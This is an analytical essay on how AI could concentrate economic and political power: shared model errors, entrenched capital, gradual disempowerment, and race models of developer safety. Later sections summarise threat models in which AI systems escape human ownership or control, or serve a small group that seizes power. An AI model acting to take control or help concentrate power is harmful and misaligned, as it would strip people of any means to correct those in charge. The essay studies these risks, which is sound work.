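Economists used to think that the fortunes of single firms hardly mattered to a large economy, because one firm's bad year would offset another's good one. If an economy had a million equal and independent firms, and each firm's output typically varied by 12% a year, total output would vary by only 0.012%.

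Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this reasoning fails when a few firms are very large. If every firm is equally volatile, the volatility of the economy is

σ × √((S₁/Y)² + (S₂/Y)² + …)

where σ is the volatility of one firm, S₁, S₂ and so on are the firms' sales, and Y is the country's GDP. Squaring the shares gives large firms most of the weight. If one firm had sales worth 10% of GDP and all the others were tiny, its shocks alone would make the economy vary by 1.2%, a hundred times as much as with equal firms.

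For the United States in 2008, the square root was 5.3%, so Gabaix's formula predicts a volatility of 0.63% (12% × 5.3%) in productivity growth. He argues that ordinary knock-on effects would raise this to about 1.7% for GDP, roughly the size of a normal business cycle. In a direct test, he found that shocks specific to the 100 largest American firms could explain about a third of the variation in growth. Smaller countries can depend on a single company. In 2000, Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth.

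These shocks include strikes and successful inventions as well as bad decisions by chief executives, so the one-third figure measures how much large firms matter and is only weak evidence of how well anyone runs them.

The effect of concentration also depends on whether large firms are steadier than small ones. Gabaix assumed that a large firm's growth varies as much in percentage terms as a small one's. He pointed out that if Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets, the new ones would face the same company-wide shocks as the old ones. But a large firm could instead be a collection of fairly separate businesses whose good and bad years cancel out.

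Yeh (2025), in *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship*, used data on all American employers and found that large firms are less volatile. After allowing for this, the share of fluctuations that Gabaix's mechanism explains fell to 15%. The article calls this figure a lower bound, but Yeh's earlier summary, *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* (2021), calls it the most the mechanism can explain, so it is best to treat it as a rough estimate.

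However, growth may stop making firms much steadier while they are still quite small, so a large firm may gain little stability by growing larger. In *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth* (2025), Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi studied French manufacturers from 2000 to 2019. Volatility fell steeply with size among firms that sold less than about €350,000 a year, but changed little with size above that level.

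A company's business outside AI probably matters more than its size. Google could fall back on its advertising if demand for AI disappointed, but a company that sells chips, cloud services and models to AI users could see all three fail for the same reason.

### Many firms, one model

A single error can also spread across thousands of independently owned companies if they rely on the same AI model. This is usually called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere, which exposes the whole harvest to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

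In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can ask its own recruiter to rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The recruiters make mistakes independently of each other, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

Sharing a more accurate algorithm can make two firms less likely to hire the best candidate. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 76% of the time. When she isn't ranked first, she is ranked too low for either firm to hire her. If both firms use their own recruiters, one of them hires her 84% of the time, because one recruiter often spots her when the other doesn't. If both use the algorithm, one of them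 hires her only 76% of the time.

Yet neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter alone. With both using the algorithm, each has a 38% chance of hiring her, and one that switched back by itself would have a 37.2% chance. If both switched back, each would have a 42% chance, but either could then do better still by returning to the algorithm while its rival kept its recruiter.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a trap like this exists however accurate the recruiters are, as long as two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival is a worse judge. A large enough improvement in the algorithm removes the trap. In the example, an algorithm that found the best candidate more than 84% of the time would beat the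 two recruiters.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics make too much of monoculture (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They note that the 2021 model produces only a modest loss, under particular conditions. People also share mistakes, such as overrating attractive candidates. A firm that notices good candidates whom the shared system overlooks can profit by hiring them.

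Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one system can combine many opinions. In their simulation of hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose the best people, separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. But somebody still has to produce the separate estimates, and firms may stop paying for them once a good shared system exists. The objection they take most seriously is that a shared system may stop exploring. If it hides a candidate after a few recruiters have scrolled past her, nobody may ever find out that she was good.

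*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the damage in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But hiring limits the total loss because the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so when every firm underrates one candidate, another candidate gets the job. If a model that writes software for thousands of companies has a flaw, no similar gain offsets the companies' losses, so they add up.

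### How often different models make the same mistake

Companies could avoid sharing errors by using different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

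Kim and colleagues also used language models to rank real CVs for simulated employers, who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, that figure would have been 0.3%.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a set of mostly easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were almost as correlated between models from different providers as between models from the same provider, with 0.46 against 0.53 on the first set and 0.38 against 0.40 on the second.

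Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 competition mathematics questions, and every model got the same 17 questions (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of those questions, but the result suggests that having several backup models protects users less than the pairwise correlations imply.

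Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 or so items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Dividing 9 by 1 + (8 × 0.39) gives 2.2, so the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models with the right answer were sometimes outvoted.

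Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that rate rose slightly.

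The reason is that some shared errors are coincidences. Two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and only the second term depends on the correlation r. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, they are both wrong 4% of the time even when their errors are independent. A more accurate model may therefore be a better check than a more unusual one.

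Forecasting is closer to the judgements that investors make. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors, since two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The models were also from around 2024 and forecast much worse than people on the site. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, but the test was too weak to rule it out.

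The exam results are good evidence that consulting five models gives far fewer than five independent opinions, but much weaker evidence that models are more alike than the people they replace. Some questions are hard for everybody, so a class of students would also tend to get the same ones wrong.

### What regulators worry about

Financial regulators have begun to treat reliance on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the whole system. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the concern in April 2025, and that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, reached similar conclusions. About three quarters of British financial firms were using AI by late 2024. The Treasury can bring suppliers under direct supervision by designating them as ones whose failure would threaten the financial system.

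Shelby is particularly concerned about failures that nobody notices. A bank's lending model may keep scoring applications on time while its scores get steadily worse, because the customers have changed or the supplier has altered the model. Outage monitoring would not detect the problem. If many banks used the same supplier, they could all make similar bad loans for months.

A second supplier protects a bank much better against an outage than against this kind of error. If one company's servers fail, another's will probably still be running. But measurements by Chen and by Kim and colleagues suggest that the second company's model would make many of the same mistakes.

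### Why counting owners can mislead

This is a problem for critics who measure concentration by counting companies, because separate companies can make the same mistakes. Ten developers with separate boards may still read the same research, buy the same chips and expect the same growth in demand. Their investors may ask why they aren't doing what their rivals do, and an executive who fails along with everyone else is easier to forgive than one who fails alone. If the developers all follow the same fashion, the correlation between their errors could easily be 0.5 or more.

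A single large company could in principle do better. If it ran ten projects with independent 20% chances of failure, its losses would have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, compared with 30 for ten separate companies whose errors had a correlation of 0.5. The number of owners affects the formula only through r, so the single company is safer whenever its projects' failures are less correlated than those of its would-be rivals.

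It is hard to keep projects that independent under one owner, because they share a budget, a chief executive and usually a view of the future. The owner can also quickly move all the money into one favourite project, whereas ten separate companies would each have to make that choice. Separate ownership therefore gives some protection, but less than the number of companies suggests. For example, breaking up a large AI developer would do little to reduce this risk if its successors kept training similar models on the same chips for the same customers.

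## The case that wealth and power from AI would entrench their holders

A society can live with large mistakes more easily if it can replace the people who made them. Great fortunes have usually not lasted, because heirs squandered them, wars destroyed them or newer companies overtook the old ones. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, makes the fullest argument that AI could make such fortunes last. They expect that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly all wealth will end up with the people who are richest when machines replace human labour, or with their heirs.

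Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because rich people save more and earn higher returns, inequality grows from one generation to the next unless something like a war interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

### Why accumulating capital used to limit itself

Capital here means everything productive except labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. So far it has mostly needed people to operate it. If a bakery with two bakers buys a third oven, the oven stands idle much of the day. So when owners add equipment faster than the workforce grows, each piece earns less, and wages rise because well-equipped workers produce more. In rich countries, capital's share of national income has historically ranged from 20% to 40%, though it has recently reached 44% in American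 business outside farming.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, or σ, to measure how easily capital can replace labour. It is the percentage by which firms increase their equipment per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of equipment. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), a reply to the essay, gives an example in which relative wages rise by 10% and firms respond with 20% more equipment per worker, so σ is 2.

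If capital per worker grows by a factor of g while σ and technology stay the same, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

g^(1 − 1/σ)

The exponent is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. If capital starts with a third of all income, its share changes as follows.

| σ | Capital per worker doubles | Grows 100 times | Grows 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
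| 0.5 | 20% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 83% | 98% |

Most studies put σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital doesn't easily replace labour. Capital's share hasn't collapsed, as it does in the top row, because most inventions let each worker do more, so the effective supply of labour has grown roughly in step with capital.

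### If machines could replace workers

A robot that does a baker's whole job doesn't need a baker beside it. The thousandth such robot can be nearly as useful as the first, so σ would rise above 1 and the economy would move to the bottom row of the table. Trammell and Patel call the end point full automation, where machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, possibly for high wages, but wages would be a vanishing share of total income. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when this will happen.

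Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but he thinks a rise to 100% needs very special conditions. Labour becomes worthless only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is infinite, so that people have no advantage over machines in any task. Otherwise, capital's share can approach 100% only if capital keeps growing without limit. For that to happen, each new machine must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers demand for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out. If savers want another 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

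That hurdle may be lower than it looks. If chips lose value because next year's chips do the same work for less money, next year's investor also gets more computing power for each dollar, so each unit of computing power doesn't have to earn as much. Capital also doesn't have to earn all income for its owners to become entrenched. Most people who worry about entrenchment would still worry if capital earned 75% of all income and the same few families kept most of the capital.

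Another possibility is that people will always pay for other people's work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, while new and better-paid kinds of work appeared. He expects people to keep preferring human company, human art and human podcasters. He also thinks Trammell and Patel are inconsistent, because they assume that envy will survive in a world of plenty but the desire for other people won't.

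Thompson is probably right that some of this demand would last, but the people who come to own most of the capital would be those who spend the least. If owners received 95% of national income, spent a tenth of it and used half of that spending to buy human services, those purchases would be less than 5% of national income. In a rich enough economy, that could still give everyone else a very comfortable living, but it wouldn't stop the owners from getting further ahead of them in wealth.

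### How fortunes pull apart

People already own very unequal amounts of capital. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans owe at least as much as they own. If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would resemble that of wealth. Income would probably be even more unequal than wealth is now, because automation would add little to the value of the houses that poorer families own and a lot to the value of shares, which mostly belong to the rich. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

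*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a calculation by the financier Steven Rattner that Anthropic's 5,300 or so founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the end of the company's first day of trading in November 2026. The 45 million families in the bottom third of American households had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The average was about $82 million for the founders and employees and $9,600 for the families. The comparison partly reflects how little the poorer families own after subtracting their debts, and the share price could fall.

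If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would stay at its new level. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep growing, because small differences in saving and returns compound. A $1 million fortune growing at 3% a year reaches $19 million after a century, while one growing at 5% reaches $132 million, nearly seven times as much. The same gap would open between two families who started with equal fortunes and both earned 5%, if one spent two fifths of its return every year and the other spent nothing.

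The gap would widen much faster in an economy that machines could expand by themselves. Trammell and Patel think returns there would probably be many times higher than 5%. If two equal fortunes grew at 30% and 20% a year, the larger would be about 3,000 times the smaller after a century.

Rich investors may also keep earning higher returns than smaller investors. A large fund can afford better advice and can buy into young companies before the public can. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Anthropic and SpaceX have listed since the essay came out, but by the time ordinary investors could buy Anthropic's shares, its private backers had already captured most of the growth.

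New entrepreneurs have regularly disrupted this process, since a founder with a good idea and no money could end up richer than her investors. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once AI systems do the inventing, because the entrepreneurs would be capital that someone already owns. Skill at investing would also matter less, since everyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice. The winners would be those who started rich, saved most, took roughly the risks that the Kelly rule recommends, and found ways to stop themselves or their heirs from spending the money. A trust run by an AI system might follow its creator's instructions far more faithfully than heirs would.

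This is awkward for the defence of concentrated capital, because market selection would then mostly reward patience and early wealth.

### How wealth becomes power

A very rich person can still lose a lawsuit, an election or a market, so wealth alone doesn't entrench anyone. Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2004), in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth*, argue that political influence plausibly depends on what people control, not what they own. Outside the United States and Britain, wealthy families often multiply their control with a pyramid of companies. A family might own 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, which owns 51% of a fourth. The family can outvote everyone else at all four, but if the fourth company loses $1 billion, the family bears only $68 million of the loss.

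A politician who wants jobs or investment from the fourth company has to deal with the family as if it owned the whole company. Morck and colleagues describe how such families seem to use this influence to hold back capital markets and put up barriers against new firms, which then protects the families' control. They call the result economic entrenchment and regard it as one stable state that an economy can fall into but need not.

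A comparison of 39 countries found that income per person grew faster from 1994 to 1996 where self-made billionaires' wealth was large relative to the economy in 1993, and more slowly where inherited billionaire wealth was large. Both results held after allowing for initial income, investment and education. But that is a short period, and inherited fortunes may simply stand out more in countries where few people are getting rich. If the pattern is real, today's AI fortunes, most of which are new, are less of a concern than what happens when their owners pass them on.

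But people in power don't always resist change. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models rulers who know that new technology would enrich the economy but might cost them their position. In an invented example, power is worth $10 billion to a ruler who blocks a new technology and $12 billion to one who allows it and keeps power. The ruler picks the option with the higher expected value.

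| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power: block / allow | Expected value: block / allow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivals | 50% / 45% | $5.0bn / $5.4bn | Allow |
| Ahead but vulnerable | 90% / 60% | $9.0bn / $7.2bn | Block |
| Almost impossible to remove | 99% / 98% | $9.9bn / $11.8bn | Allow |

Rulers are most likely to block a new technology when their hold on power is neither weak nor fully secure. A ruler with strong rivals may well lose power anyway, so blocking gains little, and a ruler whom nobody can remove has nothing to fear from the technology. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) used the model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while landowning aristocrats in Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed industrialisation. Threats from abroad make blocking less likely, because a ruler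 who keeps the economy backward may lose a war.

Applied loosely to AI, the model suggests that a company with close rivals would gain little by lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out, while one with a large but insecure lead would gain a lot. It also means that healthy innovation doesn't prove people can remove whoever is in charge, since an owner who felt completely safe might welcome every new invention and still keep control after a series of terrible decisions.

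Changing the formal rules may not be enough to dislodge people who hold wealth and power from AI. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a model that separates the formal power granted by law from the power people have in practice. In the model, landowners who lose formal power when a country becomes democratic can win back much of what they lost by spending more on lobbying or private force. Larger fortunes would make that spending easier.

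### When institutions stop needing people

Workers, taxpayers and soldiers have some influence over the powerful because the powerful need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is the main reason economies and states have served human interests at all. A government that lives on income tax has to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, it would have more reason to look after the companies.

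Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without anyone seizing power. In their account, a firm replaces staff with AI because its competitors do, and a ministry does the same because it is cheaper. Leaders who refuse to automate fall behind. These changes also reinforce each other, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that there may be no single moment when people would know to resist.

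*Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, notes that taking or holding power has always required many people who might not cooperate, such as soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. AI agents might be far more loyal. Gunitsky (2026) writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that autocrats usually have to choose between capable subordinates who might overthrow them and loyal ones who govern badly. AI could help autocrats watch their officials or do without them, but Gunitsky doesn't think this will be easy. He opens with a Stanisław Lem fable in which a suspicious king merges himself with his capital city and his own dreams then plot against him.

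AI could also help the public hold leaders to account, as long as elections still decide who leads. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They argue that people can have leverage because they can destroy things, even when nobody needs them to produce anything. They also argue that societies could design new ways of sharing power once work no longer distributes it. They compare designing these to going to the gym, which people took up when their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

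In a comment under the essay, Jan Kulveit answered that the ability to make a biological weapon threatens other people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A government facing millions of people with that ability would also have a strong reason to control them more tightly. Kulveit's argument is the stronger one. Elections, courts and divided control over the armed forces seem a much sounder basis for shared power than the threat of mass destruction, but they would have to survive while their usual supports weaken.

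Power is still fairly dispersed. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power if armies and police forces came to rely on AI for protection against other AI, though the top developers are currently only months apart.

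### How likely extreme concentration is

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold should add only about 11.5 percentage points to their overall forecast for this scenario.

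The number combines the writer's gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Other guesses differ a lot. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives a chance of more than 50% that the world is heading by default for stable autocracy, which is a broader outcome than rule by fewer than 25 people.

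Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or an elected leader teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk. They are less likely mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

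This suggests that people who worry about AI billionaires should worry at least as much about presidents. But the 8% doesn't include the companies' part in the other routes, and a president who wanted to team up with a leading developer could more easily make a deal with one founder than with ten boards.

Economic decline for most people could also make these routes easier. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the researcher Rose Hadshar argues that people who have lost their economic importance are less able to resist a power grab, and that confusion about what is true may keep them from noticing one. Good intentions at the top wouldn't remove the danger. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that even the wisest supreme leader is a single point of failure, since somebody else can take the position, and people will fight harder for it the more power it carries.

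### Whether human owners would keep control

Several critics think Trammell and Patel worry about the wrong owners. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but says they don't defend the assumptions that humans will still own most of the capital, that humans will still understand and control what happens to it, and that everyone will respect property claims of unlimited size. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who compares relying on property law against superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

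AI systems might end up with the capital even if the law were still enforced. If they could own property, the wealth of those instructed to earn the highest return would outgrow that of human investors, for the same reason one family's wealth can outgrow another's. Kulveit adds that the most valuable assets may be new ones that people don't understand well enough to buy in time. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine machines that can do everything but still obey human owners and the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control, and if they did keep it, he expects ideas about property would change a great deal.

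These objections seriously weaken the prediction that today's shareholders will own everything in the 22nd century, but they weaken the worry about entrenchment much less. When property rights break down, the people who benefit aren't usually those who have nothing. If the law stopped deciding who owned the data centres, whoever commanded the machines or the army would probably decide, and that person would be even harder to remove than a shareholder. Ideas about property could instead change through democratic politics, as Thompson seems to hope, but only while voters still had some influence.

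### Whether wealth matters if everyone has enough

Zvi also doubts that wealth inequality is a problem in itself. He says he wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and his family didn't age or die. He cites the economist Tom Holden, who argues that people should care about what others consume rather than what they own, because an owner who reinvests everything and lives modestly takes little away from anyone else.

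The arithmetic supports them on poverty. If output per person were 100 times what it is today, a 1% tax on it could give everyone today's average income. Even if labour income fell to zero, the tax needed to keep everybody comfortable would be tiny.

Somebody would still have to choose to levy the tax. Zvi concedes that the best argument against extreme wealth is that it turns into power, and that people are often right to fear this. Once people can neither strike nor vote anyone out, their share of the 1% depends on the owners' goodwill. They could be very well off and still have no way to correct a mistake by the people in charge.

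### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital that all major countries would have to adopt. The rate needed to stop fortunes diverging isn't necessarily high. If large fortunes grow at 5% a year and ordinary savings at 3%, an annual tax of about 1.9% on the large fortunes would keep the ratio between the two constant. If those growth rates were 30% and 20%, the tax would need to be about 7.7%.

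Capital moves easily, however, and automation would make it move faster. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment in the other. The low-tax country would then hold twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after nearly a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. A country that attracted them might soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

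Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax on the return to capital would hurt workers, because savers can respond by saving less. Consider a textbook economy in which σ is 1, capital earns a third of income, equipment loses 5% of its value a year and savers insist on a 4% return after tax. With a 50% tax on the return, only projects that return at least 8% before tax get built. In the long run, there is 42% less capital and wages are 17% lower. For every $100 the economy used to produce, pay falls from $66.70 to $55.50 and the tax raises $8.50, so workers are worse off even if they receive all of the revenue.

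Albrecht adds that easier substitution makes this worse, because firms that can easily replace people with machines also cut back more on machines when machines become more expensive. The features that let capital grow explosively in Trammell and Patel's scenario therefore also make capital hard to tax.

This is a real cost, but the example overstates it for the tax they propose. The tax would raise revenue at once, while the capital stock would shrink over years, so workers would gain at first. The example also taxes every saver. If the tax applied only to fortunes above $1 billion, everyone below that line would still earn the full return on a 4% project, and they might gradually buy or build much of what the billionaires no longer wanted. Total investment would then fall less, and ownership would spread. How much this would help depends on how much smaller savers can invest and whether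 they have access to good projects. Trammell and Patel suggest helping them pool their money and encouraging fast-growing companies to go public.

They accept that growth would still suffer. In an economy where machines build machines, lower saving reduces the growth rate itself, not just the level of income. A flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would avoid that because it applies whether people spend now or later. But very few people would still end up owning the capital. The choice between the two taxes depends on whether one mainly fears poverty, which a consumption tax can prevent, or power that nobody can take back.

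A tax on capital also reduces the reward for success. The earlier example was a $1 billion training method that will probably fail. If profits were taxed at 50%, with no relief for failures, an investor would need a success to earn $10 billion before tax instead of $5 billion, and some worthwhile projects wouldn't happen. Trammell and Patel point out that this matters less as automation advances, because society no longer has to reward people for work that machines do. The conflict between taxing capital and rewarding success is therefore greatest during the transition, when human founders still make the important decisions.

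Inheritance taxes should discourage people less than taxes on what they use themselves, because a founder keeps the whole fortune for life and about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Morck and colleagues' results suggest that inherited fortunes are also the ones to worry about, and in the model by Fargione and colleagues, a tax on the largest inheritances was enough to stop wealth concentrating without limit. Taxes on land and natural resources wouldn't slow growth or drive capital abroad, but those resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them wouldn't hold back fortunes that grow from the other 95%.

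The weakness of an inheritance tax is that it applies only at death. The founders of today's AI companies may run them for decades, and if Trammell and Patel are even roughly right about where AI is going, those decades will determine who has power afterwards. Zvi expects AI to cure ageing, in which case the tax might never fall due. Even an annual tax can leave founders in control if they can pay it by selling non-voting shares.

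## The case that a few AI developers are safer than many

Some people who work on AI safety think that danger grows with the number of developers. Rivals may push each other to skip precautions, and even if they don't, the least worried developer can take a risk that endangers everyone. A tax on capital might keep AI fortunes from becoming permanent, but it wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model next year.

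### How a race reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a random skill level between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

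A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

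s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Each of the five will probably lose, so its own recklessness costs it something in only a fifth of cases, while cutting safety improves its chance of winning as much as before.

The result also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams and to five. When µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution makes up for the widest possible gap in skill, but when µ is 5, it makes up for only a fifth of that gap.

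| Chance of disaster, two teams / five teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% / 80% | 67% / 83% | 67% / 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% / 60% | 56% / 72% | 42% / 67% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 0% / 0% | 3% / 1% | 10% / 22% |

Adding teams lowers the risk only when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. When everyone's skill is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and adding teams usually shrinks that lead. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were almost completely ignorant of teams' skill. Today's developers publish test scores and can try each other's models, so the case where skill is public is probably closer to their situation.

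The model supports mergers less strongly than it first appears to. In the first column, merging five teams into four at e = 1 lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%, while halving the enmity between the five teams instead lowers it to 60%. Most of the benefit of concentration comes with the last merger, when two teams become one and the race ends. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging, but they also recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, none of which requires more concentrated ownership.

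In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer in fifth place can release something dangerous too, which makes a crowded field look riskier than it does in the model. On the other hand, the model leaves out staff and customers who prefer careful companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls their influence a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He accepts that commercial pressure also discourages caution, and that a company gains influence by leading but speeds up the whole field. This is one competitor's account of his own strategy, so it is hard to know how far to rely on it.

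### The most optimistic developer decides

Having many AI developers can be dangerous even if none of them is greedy or in a hurry. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want the best for everyone and disagree only about whether some step is a good idea. If any of them can take it alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

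If each of N actors has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5%, that is 23% for five actors and 64% for twenty.

More actors help when the mistake is needless caution, just as Sah's ten investors were less likely than one to miss a strange but good idea. Whether many actors are better than few therefore depends on which mistake is worse. If a developer wrongly holds back a useful model, another can release a similar one next year, but nobody can take back the copies once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

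The 64% figure holds only if AI developers err independently, and they probably don't. If all twenty shared a single judgement half the time, the figure would fall to 35%. Shared thinking therefore reduces the chance that one developer will be reckless alone, though it makes it more likely that they will all make the same mistake.

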